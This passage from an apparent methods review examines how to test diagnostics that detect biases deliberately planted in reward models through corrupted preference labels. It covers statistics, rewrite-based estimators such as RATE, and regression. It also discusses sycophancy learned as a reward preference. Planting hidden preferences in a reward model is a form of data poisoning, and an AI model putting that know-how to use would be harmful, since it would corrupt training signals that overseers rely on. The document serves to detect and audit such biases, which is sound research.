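Suppose the diagnostic in the table also reported 12 unplanned features. If all of them counted as false, the false discovery rate would be 22/38 = 0.58. If direct tests confirmed nine of them, the rate would fall to 13/38 = 0.34.

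### When the diagnostic answers in words

Some diagnostics describe a bias in a sentence, and someone has to decide whether the sentence matches the marker. For example, a diagnostic might return "sounds eager" when the marker is "starts with Sure". As part of a check on their edited responses, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 1 to 5, where 3 means a related concept that lacks key specifics and 4 means essentially the same thing. "Sounds eager" would probably get a 3, so whether it counts as a recovery depends on the experimenter's cut-off.

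Another approach is to compare which responses each description applies to. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write each candidate feature as a short true-or-false program that can be run on the data, and they merge two candidates only if their programs pick out sufficiently similar sets of texts. The same comparison can match a report to a planted marker. Suppose 200 responses have the marker, which is starting with "Sure", and 300 fit the report "sounds eager", including 180 of those 200. Then 60 per cent of the eager responses have the marker, and 90 per cent of the marked responses sound eager. Plumb and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of these shares. They also let several narrow reports count together, so "starts with Sure" and "starts with Certainly" could jointly match a planted preference for affirmative openings.

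Overlap can't distinguish the two descriptions if the eager responses in the sample are exactly those that start with "Sure". The experimenter can separate them by using the reward model to score eager responses without "Sure" and flat ones with it. The broader description may turn out to be better, since a reward model trained to favour "Sure" may have learned to favour eagerness in general. If the bias is instead a programmed bonus for the exact word, the narrow description is correct, apart from any preference the original model already had.

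Alavi's results show how much a score can depend on the matching rule. Alavi preregistered the hypothesis that the procedure would confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five image data sets, with a precision of at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the confirmed descriptions would name a true shortcut. A description matched if it contained a word from a list fixed in advance. The strict rule accepted only the listed forms, while a lenient rule, also fixed in advance, removed plural endings before checking for a match.

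| Data set | Known shortcuts | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Precision (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | found | found | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Waterbirds-2S | background, watermark | background only | found | 0.50 / 0.64 |
| UrbanCars | background, second object | background only | found | 0.53 / 0.67 |
| CelebA | gender | found | found | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Spawrious | location | missed | missed | 0.56 and 0.00 on its two parts |
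| Data sets found | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | |

The verdicts are for one random seed. The precision figures are averages over three seeds for the first three data sets and come from that one seed for the other two. The hypothesis failed under the strict rule and passed under the lenient one because the procedure had produced the plurals "watermarks" and "animals", but the lists contained only the singular forms.

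Even the lenient rule missed descriptions that a person would probably accept. "Seaside", "coastal" and "forested" clearly refer to backgrounds, but they were not on the list. On the harder part of Spawrious, the procedure confirmed "lush, tropical background", which also did not match.

Results on Waterbirds and CelebA also cast doubt on the pass. On Waterbirds, the first round with that seed confirmed nine descriptions, but only four matched, a precision of 0.44, so the result may depend on averaging over seeds. On CelebA, the match was the word "beard", and no description survived the checks when Alavi later repeated the search with two more seeds.

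Fixing the rule in advance stopped Alavi from choosing whichever rule gave the better result, but it didn't ensure that the word lists were complete. Applying the matching rule to descriptions produced for control models would be a further safeguard. If 20 per cent of those descriptions also counted as finding the marker, a recovery rate of 80 per cent would be less impressive.

### What a small test can establish

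Planting a bias by training means training a new model for each trial, so tests are often small. If a diagnostic recovers $k$ of $n$ planted biases, a common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

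If a diagnostic recovers eight of ten planted biases, the 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate is 0.49 to 0.94, so it might find half of such biases or nearly all of them. The interval narrows to 0.58 to 0.92 with 16 of 20 and to 0.71 to 0.87 with 80 of 100. Comparing two diagnostics is even harder. If one recovers eight of ten and the other five of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35, so two equally good methods could easily show a gap this large. Wang and colleagues note that the error bars in their recovery experiment are wide because they had ten runs per condition.

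A diagnostic that raises no false alarms in a test can also still have a high false-positive rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent null features is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on $f$, which is about $3/n$ for large $n$. With no false alarms in ten null features, the limit is 26 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 features. By the same calculation, Alavi's check of 50 edited images, which found none damaged, gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the damage rate.

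Both calculations assume independent trials. Null features measured on the same responses from the same model are not independent, and neither are ten runs of a diagnostic on one model with a planted bias. Those runs show how consistent the diagnostic is on that model, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on another.

### Testing many candidates

An automated search may test hundreds of candidate features. Wang and colleagues' main configuration tests 320. If all were null and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, 16 would pass on average.

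The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each candidate needs a p-value below 0.05/320 = 0.00016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also makes real biases harder to detect. In the earlier example, with a true effect of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.40, the recovery rate would drop from 80 to 13 per cent. Restoring it to 80 per cent would take about 3.2 times as many counterfactual pairs.

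Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by searching on one set of prompts and validating on another. They correct only for the candidates that reach validation, which is valid because the validation prompts weren't used to select them. With ten candidates per topic, the limit is 0.005, and the bias in the example would pass 47 per cent of the time if it survived the search. They acknowledge that even this correction may be too conservative, but they give priority to avoiding false positives.

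Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the $m$ p-values in ascending order, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the first $k$ candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava then retest those candidates on held-out data. If 20 of 320 candidates pass, the p-value cutoff is 0.0031, which would recover about 40 per cent of biases like the one in the example. But if the planted bias is the only real one among the candidates, it usually has to pass at $k = 1$, where the cutoff equals Bonferroni's.

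## Do counterfactual rewrites measure a known effect correctly?

Counterfactual diagnostics usually rely on a language model to rewrite responses, which often changes more than the feature under test. There is good evidence that one rewriting method, RATE, does not detect effects that are absent, but almost none that rewriting correctly measures the size of a bias that a reward model has learned.

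### Three estimators

Statisticians call the quantity these methods try to measure the average treatment effect (ATE). For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ be a response with the feature and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. Then

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. A data set contains only one of the two versions, so the investigator has to produce a substitute for the other.

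The average can also cover only the responses that have the feature (the effect on the treated, ATT) or only those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, ATU). Reber and colleagues found that these can differ substantially in real reward models. Using a program to insert a planted marker into unmarked responses measures the ATU, so a diagnostic's estimate should be compared with the ATU.

The simplest estimator involves no rewriting. It subtracts the average score of responses without the feature from the average score of responses with it, so it also includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups.

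The other two estimators use a language model to rewrite responses. $\text{Re}(y,1)$ denotes a rewrite of $y$ meant to have the feature, and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ denotes one meant to lack it. The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with its rewrite, while RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Both then average over all responses.

| Estimator | If $y$ has the feature | If $y$ lacks the feature |
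|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ |
| RATE | $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a film review that is full of typing errors and starts with a vowel, the feature under test. The original begins "It wsa great to see smoe" and scores −7.6. Asked for a version that starts with a consonant, GPT-4o wrote "Great to see some" and corrected the spelling without being told to. This raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the opening "It was great" but not the errors, and it also scores −5.6. The single-rewrite method compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalised opening vowels. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

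Their other example has no typos and starts with a consonant. The original and its rewrite both score −5.2, and the second rewrite scores −5.1. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts that RATE compares contain the stray "ex". If these two reviews were the whole data set, the plain difference would be −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate −1.0 and the RATE estimate −0.05.

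The error of the single rewrite follows a simple formula. Suppose that rewriting in itself raises the score by $c_1$ for responses that have the feature and by $c_0$ for those that lack it, and that a share $\pi$ of the responses have it. Adding the feature then overstates its effect by $c_0$, and removing it understates the effect by $c_1$, so the average error is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_0 - \pi\,c_1$$

In the two-review example, $c_1 = 2$, $c_0 = 0$ and $\pi = 0.5$, which gives −1.0. If rewriting improves all responses equally, the errors cancel when half of the responses have the feature. If the investigator only adds the feature, the errors don't cancel, and the estimate is too high by $c_0$ even if the feature is unrelated to everything else in the data.

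Some results from He and colleagues fit this pattern. For their best explainer, adding the named behaviour to the losing response raised the score for 65.3 per cent of explanations, and removing it from the winning response lowered the score for 58.6 per cent. Addition succeeded more often than removal in eight of the nine combinations of fully trained explainer and reward model. A general gain from rewriting would produce this difference, because it helps a response pass the addition test and makes the removal test harder to pass. But behaviours may instead be easier to add than to remove.

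The choice of estimator can greatly change the measured effect on ordinary data. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with their scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, before and after rewriting for length. The original answers score between 0.079 and 0.140. The estimated effect of greater length, averaged over the eight answers, is 0.019 with the single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE.

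Eight answers are too few for a firm estimate, and nobody knows the true effect. RATE's estimate may also be too low. One of the short answers has a bullet that reads "Smaller form factors available". After GPT-4o lengthened the answer and shortened it again, that bullet had become a full sentence. If the shortened texts are generally longer than the originals, RATE is comparing responses that differ less in length, and some of the effect it removes is real.

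### Tests where the true effect is about zero

Reber and colleagues ran two experiments where they knew roughly what the right answer was. In the first, they added typos only to IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a widely used open reward model, and estimated the effect of starting with a vowel as they increased the share of misspelt words. They expected the true effect to be close to zero at every level. The plain difference and the single rewrite both moved further below zero as the typos increased, while RATE stayed near zero.

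The second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language encoder. The classifier scores how positive a text is, and its score should not depend on length. The team sorted IMDB reviews into four groups by length and sentiment, and drew 11 data sets from them. In the first data set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The paper reports 9,374 reviews in each data set, but the counts in its appendix, which exclude texts too long for the classifier, add up to about 9,148.

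As expected, the plain difference rose steeply with the correlation, because in the last data set comparing long reviews with short ones is the same as comparing positive reviews with negative ones. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not change.

The drift would make sense if rewriting made the sentiment of a review clearer. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score and lengthening a short negative one would lower it, so both changes would look like a penalty for length. With equal numbers in all four groups, the long negative and short positive reviews would cancel this out.

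These are good tests of false positives. The feature has little or no effect but is correlated with something the model does respond to, which is the situation most likely to mislead a diagnostic. However, the planted correlation was only in the evaluation data, so the models did not learn a bias from it. Neither experiment therefore measures recovery, and a method that returned zero for every feature would have passed both.

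A third experiment used a feature whose effect was presumably not zero. The team estimated how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness on 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a data set with human ratings, while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The plain difference grew with the correlation, while the RATE estimate stayed much closer to constant. This shows that RATE is more stable but not that it is accurate, because the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM is unknown and an estimator that always returned half of it would be equally stable.

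### When the second rewrite doesn't cancel the error

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide the features of a response into the target feature $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic) and features $\xi$ that it might change (such as spelling). The first assumption is that the new $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the target feature or removing it. The second is that the score is a sum with no interaction between $\xi$ and the rest:

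$$R = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_\xi(X,\xi)$$

For a response that has the feature, the expected value of RATE's comparison is then

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi\big] = R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z)$$

which is the effect of the feature alone. If the scores are also bounded and the responses are independent draws, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many responses. The team are modest about the theorem. They offer it as proof that the method can work in some circumstances, and say there is no reason to expect in advance that imperfect rewrites would give a causal estimate.

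A planted marker could easily break the first assumption. When GPT-4o rewrote chat responses to be more positive, two of the published rewrites began with "Certainly!". Both kept the word when they were rewritten again to be negative, so a bonus for "Certainly!" would have cancelled out. But suppose a rewriter uses the word in 80 per cent of its positive rewrites and 30 per cent of its negative ones, and the reward model has a planted bonus of 1.0 for it. RATE would then report an effect of 0.5 for positive sentiment, even if sentiment had no effect.

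Lists are another likely case. Turning prose into a list tends to shorten it, and the reverse tends to lengthen it. If the reward model also gives longer responses higher scores, some of that effect ends up in the estimate for lists, even after a second rewrite.

The second assumption fails if the marker affects the reward more in some texts than in others. Suppose the reward model adds 1.0 for the marker in clean text but 0.4 in text with typos, and half of the responses have typos. The true average effect is 0.7. RATE compares two texts that GPT-4o has already cleaned up, so its estimate is 1.0.

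Such an interaction is quite plausible in a model trained on relabelled pairs. Random relabelling favours the marked response most strongly when it is much worse than the other response, so the model may learn a larger bonus for weak responses. Rewriting tends to improve weak responses, so RATE would then measure the bonus on better responses, where it is smaller.

A control rewrite is an alternative to rewriting twice. For verbosity, emoji and exclamation marks, *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts a matched control rewrite from the rewrite that changes the attribute, because rewriting can introduce systematic changes unrelated to the attribute. This method doesn't require removing the feature and then restoring it, but the control has to contain the same incidental changes as the other rewrite. If the rewriter corrects spelling when it adds an emoji but not when it has nothing to add, the subtraction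 won't remove the effect of better spelling.

### When the rewriter fails to add the marker

So far the rewriter has always made the intended change, sometimes along with others. It can also fail to make it, which usually makes the estimate too small.

Wang and colleagues checked for this in the 17 candidate biases that reached their final test. Their definition of a counterfactual pair calls for two rewrites, one with the feature and one without. To save money, they made only the rewrite with the feature and compared it with the original, reasoning that most originals lacked the feature anyway. The language model GPT-5-mini then judged how many responses had each feature before and after rewriting.

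If a feature adds the same amount $b$ to the score wherever it occurs, and rewriting raises the share of responses that contain it from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the average score rises by $b(p_1 - p_0)$. The last column of the table gives $p_1 - p_0$ for five of the 17 features.

| Feature | Before (%) | After (%) | Measured share of a uniform effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0 | 99.7 | 1.00 |
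| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.0 | 91.8 | 0.92 |
| Claims to have run a search | 14.8 | 96.0 | 0.81 |
| Affirms that vigilance is responsible | 33.1 | 99.9 | 0.67 |
| Long bullets in place of short, punchy lines | 29.7 | 77.3 | 0.48 |

For most features the loss is small, and the median factor over all 17 is 0.94. But for long bullets, a true effect of 1.0 would be measured as 0.48, which an investigator might easily mistake for a weak bias or miss.

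The two lowest factors have different causes. The rewriter almost always managed to affirm vigilance, but a third of the responses already did, so testing only the responses that lacked the feature would solve the problem. The rewriter often failed to add long bullets. Assuming it never removed them from a response that had them, it added them to 47.6 of the 70.3 per cent of responses that lacked them, a success rate of 68 per cent. Testing only the responses that lacked long bullets would therefore still give just 0.68 of the effect.

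Dividing the estimate by the rise in presence corrects for dilution if the rewrite changed nothing else, but it also magnifies any side effect of rewriting. If the feature is worth 1.0 and general tidying adds 0.2 to every rewrite, the raw estimate for long bullets is 0.68 and the "corrected" one is 1.42. The correction also treats a feature as either present or absent, so it misses differences in degree. For example, a rewriter might bold one phrase where natural responses bold ten, or lengthen bullets that were already fairly long.

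A rewrite can also pass this check and still be a poor counterfactual. One feature was a description of common mistakes that get people caught. A user had asked how to sneak into a concert, and the original response was a five-word refusal. Although told to keep the length about the same, the rewriter kept the refusal and added a sentence on nervous behaviour and mismatched identification, which brought the response to 29 words. Any change in score could come from the feature, the extra length or the partial answer to the user's question.

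Wang and colleagues made three further checks on the quality of their rewrites:

- They compared the score changes produced by three rewriters from different companies. The changes were positively correlated from one response to the next, and their distributions were mostly similar. For a bias to count in the final test, at least two of the three rewriters had to support it, which guards against one bad rewriter but not against a habit they share, such as correcting typos.
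- GPT-5-mini graded each pair from 1 to 10 on whether only the target feature had changed. Most pairs got 9 or 10. GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters, so part of the time it was grading its own work.
- A language model tried to guess the target feature from the pairs, and it usually succeeded. The intended change was therefore the most noticeable one, but a smaller change could still have affected the score.

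Automatic filters catch cruder failures. *DynaCF* (2026) discards rewrites that are empty, identical to the original or too different from it in wording. In some domains, it also discards those that don't preserve the numbers. These rules would not catch a rewrite that lacks the marker if something else had changed. The limit on wording changes could also remove the pairs that needed the most editing to add the marker, such as those in which a paragraph was turned into a list.

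Unlike these checks, the round trip in RATE uses the reward model to look for side effects. A response that has lost a feature and regained it should score the same as the original. The misspelt film review's score changes by 2.0 points. On a set of chat responses rewritten for sentiment, Reber and colleagues found that the whole distribution of ArmoRM scores had shifted after the round trip. A shift shows that rewriting changed something that affects the reward model's score, but not whether the change cancels in the RATE estimate.

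RATE's correction can hide a planted bias if the investigator is testing a different feature. Suppose the planted marker is a misspelling and the investigator, who doesn't know this, tests for informal tone. The rewriter corrects the spelling in both versions, so RATE estimates no effect. That may be correct for tone, but directly comparing the original informal and formal responses would have shown that the informal ones scored higher, and the investigator might then have found the misspelling.

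### Recovering a learned bias

No published experiment appears to have applied rewriting to a reward model trained on corrupted labels and compared the estimate with a measured true effect. Published tests of rewriting on ordinary models use other standards. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) amplifies one feature at a time, such as jargon, while trying to hold others such as length constant, then compares reward models' preferences with human judgements on 100 examples per feature. People can judge whether a preference for jargon is reasonable, but not whether the rewrites measured it correctly. Wang and colleagues added known bonuses to a reward model, but used them to test the step that proposes features, not the rewriting that measures their effects.

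*Alignment Tampering* comes closest to a recovery test. In its preference data, the keyword "AI" tended to appear in the better answer, although the labels were not corrupted. The keyword was only in the chosen response in 41.2 per cent of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.1 per cent. To test the reward model, the study used pairs of responses written by a language model, and the versions with "AI" scored 0.61 points higher on average. Without a separate measurement, such as inserting the keyword with a program, we can't tell whether 0.61 is the correct size of the effect.

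Adding a bonus to an existing model's scores would be a cheap first test, and most of its result is predictable. The same rewritten texts go to the original model and to the model with the bonus, so every difference between the two comes from the bonus. For RATE, the estimates differ by exactly

$$b\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of texts containing the marker when the rewriter was told to include it, and $p_0$ the share when it was told to leave it out. With a bonus of 1.0, and shares of 95 and 10 per cent, RATE would recover 0.85. An experimenter can find this out by counting markers in the rewrites, without running a reward model at all.

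Rewrites could measure a bias learned in training more or less accurately than a bonus for an exact word. If the rewriter writes "Certainly!" where the planted marker is "Sure", the response misses the exact-word bonus, but a trained model may have generalised and reward both. But training on corrupted labels can also change how strongly the model responds to length and quality, and rewriting changes these too. Subtracting the estimate for a control model would remove the side effects of rewriting that both models score alike. An ordinary reward model has no such control, so a recovery test should also report how far the unadjusted estimate is from the true effect.

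## Does regression on response features recover a known effect?

Regression recovers a planted effect if the investigator has measured everything else that affects the score and tends to occur with the marker. Otherwise it can show a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and collecting more responses doesn't fix this. No published study appears to have tested it on reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels, so the evidence is mostly algebra and tests in easier settings.

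### From scores to coefficients

The investigator takes two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and measures the same features of each. If $d_j$ is A's value of feature $j$ minus B's, the regression is

$$r_A - r_B = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, and $\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one more unit of feature $j$. The model has no intercept because swapping A and B should only reverse the sign of the prediction.

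The investigator can also fit preferences by passing the same weighted sum through the logistic function to get the probability that A wins, which puts the coefficients in log-odds. If the preferences come from annotators, the coefficients describe the annotators, and a reward model trained on their labels may have learned something else. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) instead fits a language model's choices between options with five attributes. It enters each comparison twice, once as a win for A and once as a win for B, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so a 98 per cent choice counts for more than a 52 per cent one. It then rescales the coefficients so that the largest is 100, which keeps their proportions but loses their absolute size, which is needed to test them against a known effect.

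Multiplying a feature's coefficient by how much the feature differs within a pair gives its contribution to that choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses these contributions to name the attribute that drove each decision.

A major advantage of regression is that it takes far less computation than RATE. To estimate the effects of 30 features from 10,000 existing responses, regression needs each response scored once, while RATE would need two rewrites of every response for every feature, or 600,000 rewrites. Regression also avoids the side effects of rewriting because it leaves the text unedited. However, the features have to vary. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a data set can measure from those its annotators express, and a preference about a feature that almost never differs within a pair belongs to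 neither group.

### Leaving out quality

Suppose that the score is

$$r = \tau m + \gamma q + e$$

where $m$ is 1 for marked responses and 0 for the rest, $q$ is quality, $\tau$ is the true effect of the marker and $e$ is unrelated noise. If marked responses have an average quality of $\bar q_1$ and the others $\bar q_0$, their average scores are $\tau + \gamma \bar q_1$ and $\gamma \bar q_0$. A regression on the marker alone gives the difference between these averages:

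$$\hat\beta = \tau + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \bar q_1 - \bar q_0$$

The term $\gamma\delta$ is omitted-variable bias. With no other features in the regression, $\hat\beta$ is the plain difference estimator. When other features are included, $\delta$ becomes the quality gap that remains between marked and unmarked responses after adjusting for them, so these features reduce the bias only to the extent that they track quality.

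The bias can be positive or negative. In both examples here, each unit of quality adds 2 points to the reward. If the marker has no effect but marked responses are 0.3 units better, the coefficient is $0 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, a false positive. If the marker adds 0.5 points but marked responses are 0.25 units worse, the coefficient is $0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$, and the diagnostic misses the planted bias.

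A larger sample shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias in place. With 10,000 responses, half of them marked, and a standard deviation of 1 for quality within each group, the false coefficient of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04.

The obvious remedy is to add a measure of quality to the regression, but any such measure contains errors. Let $\lambda$ be the share of its variance that reflects real quality, among responses that are alike in having or lacking the marker. The coefficient is then $\tau + \gamma\delta(1-\lambda)$, so a measure that is half noise removes half of the bias:

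| True effect | Quality gap | Quality left out | Quality measure half noise | Quality measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The estimate is worse if the source of the quality ratings also favors the marker. Suppose a language model judge rates marked responses 0.25 units too high but is otherwise perfect. The coefficient for a marker with a true effect of 0.5 is then $0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$, because the regression attributes the marker's effect to quality.

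Subtracting a control model's coefficient for the marker helps, but it doesn't always remove all the error. If the experimenter planted the bias by adding a bonus $b$ to an existing model's scores, the subtraction recovers $b$ exactly, whatever else the regression omits. It can be wrong if the bias was planted by training on relabelled pairs, because that can also change the weight on quality. In the relabelling example worked out earlier, the learned bonus was 1.50 and the value of one unit of quality fell from 2 to 1.26. If marked responses are 0.3 units better, the regression omits quality, and the control has no preference for the marker, the marker's coefficient is $1.50 + 1.26 \times 0.3 = 1.88$ in the planted model and $2 \times 0.3 = 0.60$ in the control. Subtracting gives 1.28, which is less than the learned bonus of 1.50.

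### Problems that remain when quality is measured

Regression has difficulty separating the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. If bold text and headers have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 3.2 for $\rho = 0.95$. A standard error of 0.10 becomes 0.32, and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect a planted effect of 0.5 only about a third of the time. The sum of the two coefficients still has a standard error of about 0.10 if both features are on the same scale. The regression can therefore detect a bias toward bold text or headers without identifying which feature is responsible.

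Many researchers penalise large coefficients to stabilise the estimates, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* does. When two features are perfectly correlated, this penalty splits the effect equally between them. A planted effect of 0.5 for bold then appears as 0.25 for bold and 0.25 for headers, which understates the bias toward bold and adds a false bias toward headers.

Lists of discovered features often contain near-duplicates. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a preference model to 50 features of SHP, a dataset of preferences taken from Reddit votes. "Is longer and more detailed" has a coefficient of 0.170, and "provides minimal detail and context" has −0.172. If every response had exactly one of these properties, the effect of detail would be the difference, 0.342, and either coefficient alone would show about half of it. Simple counts can also overlap. *Debiasing Reward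 Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts paragraphs by line breaks, so each item in a list can also count as a paragraph.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) roughly measure how much features of language model responses overlap. Their method has a language model give reasons for choosing either of two options, condenses the reasons into named dimensions, and finds a direction for each in a text encoder's representation. The 15 dimensions for responses include conciseness, efficiency, depth and descriptiveness. On average, only 54 per cent of a dimension's variation was independent of the others, compared with 84 to 90 per cent for moral dilemmas, films and wines. They calculated this after making the directions perpendicular, so the overlap between the dimensions as named may differ.

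Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, suggest a way to separate features when learning from people. They ask annotators which features mattered to a choice, then make new training pairs by swapping the other features between the two options and keeping the label. This breaks the correlation, but it depends on the annotator's explanation being right. An annotator who favours headers but mentions only accuracy would generate data in which headers seem not to matter. The equivalent for a reward model would be to swap the features and score the new responses, which means editing text again.

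Control variables cause a different problem if the marker itself changes them. Suppose an experimenter plants a preference worth 0.5 points for a fixed 50-word disclaimer, and the reward model also adds 0.01 points for every word. Inserting the disclaimer by program then raises the score by 1.0. A regression that includes total length attributes half of this to length and gives the disclaimer a coefficient of 0.5. Leaving length out can also bias the coefficient, since responses with disclaimers may be longer for other reasons. Counting only the words outside the disclaimer restores the coefficient to 1.0. Lists have no such simple solution, because turning prose into a list changes the length of the whole passage.

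A single coefficient also can't describe an effect that varies with quality. Suppose a reward model adds 2.2 points for the marker in weak responses and 0.8 in strong ones, with equal numbers of each. The true average effect is 1.5. If half of the weak responses and a tenth of the strong ones have the marker, a regression that controls for which group a response belongs to gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 1.83$$

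because least squares gives more weight to the group in which marked and unmarked responses are more evenly mixed. If the effects were +1 and −1, the true average would be zero, and no single number would reveal that the model uses the marker at all. Adding the product of marker and quality as another feature solves this, provided that the investigator thinks of it and has a good measure of quality.

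### Tests with known weights

The best evidence that regression can recover planted preferences comes from language models that choose between options. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 agents in *Self-Interpretability*, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, which each agent weighted by random numbers between −100 and 100. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent, collected 50 new choices per agent from the trained models, and estimated the weights by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

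That is a good result, but it leaves some doubt about the regression. The error may arise because the models didn't learn the weights perfectly, or because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights well. Applying the same regression to 50 choices made with exactly the planted weights would show how much of the error comes from estimation. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every estimate were half the right size. The setting was also easier than free text, because the investigators knew and controlled the attributes on which the options differed.

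Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran simulations with known weights. Each synthetic participant had weights between 1.5 and 3.0, positive or negative, on two or three of ten dimensions and zero on the rest. Each condition had 50 participants, who each made 20 noisy choices. For participants who gave no other feedback, a preference model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices with 58.7 per cent accuracy for moral dilemmas and 64.7 per cent for films. Models restricted to ten random directions reached 52.2 and 55.1 per cent.

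Those figures measure prediction. The paper does not compare the fitted weights with the true ones, so it doesn't show how often the regression found the two or three dimensions that mattered. Accurate predictions don't establish this, because when bold and headers almost always occur together, a regression that assigns the effect to the wrong one predicts nearly as well as one that assigns it correctly. The synthetic choices also depended only on the ten dimensions in the regression, so the test had no omitted variables.

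Their experiments with real people give another reason not to judge coefficients by how convincing they look. In one condition, 151 participants choosing films could confirm or remove the model's inferences about their tastes. This feedback did not improve predictions of their choices (the change was −0.7 percentage points), but the participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes.

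*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses regression to estimate how much different features of AI responses affect people's ratings, and it includes an independent check on the weight for length. Length had the largest weight, although the survey never mentioned it. Participants who asked for shorter responses more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 rating points per standard deviation of length for each standard deviation in the balance of such requests. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable association with the weight. This suggests that the weights reflect real differences between people, but it can't show that the size of any weight is correct.

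### Regression on biased labels

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley et al., 2026) comes closest to testing regression on corrupted preference labels. The study turned the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them as features. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate responses on these features and ranked the same candidates by how well they followed the constitution. A regression then predicted the rankings from the scores using the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining candidate. The fitted regression is itself a reward model, with one visible weight per feature. Unlike simpler features, these take a lot of compute to produce, since Gemma alone generated about 2.35 million grades.

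One feature was sycophancy, which the team measured by checking whether a model's assessment changed when they removed the user's opinion from the prompt. Its coefficient was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Nobody had biased these labels on purpose, so there is no known effect to compare the coefficients with. Gemma's positive coefficient is surprising because the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gemma may have favoured sycophancy itself, or sycophantic feedback may have had some other quality that Gemma favoured and the 89 features did not capture.

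The team then fine-tuned the language models on responses chosen with an added penalty on sycophancy. The penalty made all three less sensitive to the user's stated opinion, including GPT-OSS, whose coefficient was already negative. This is therefore good evidence that the feature measures sycophancy, but weak evidence about whether Gemma's fitted coefficient was right.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that constrains the coefficients of undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative. This constraint makes sense for a reward model, but a diagnostic that used it could never detect a planted preference for one of those behaviours.

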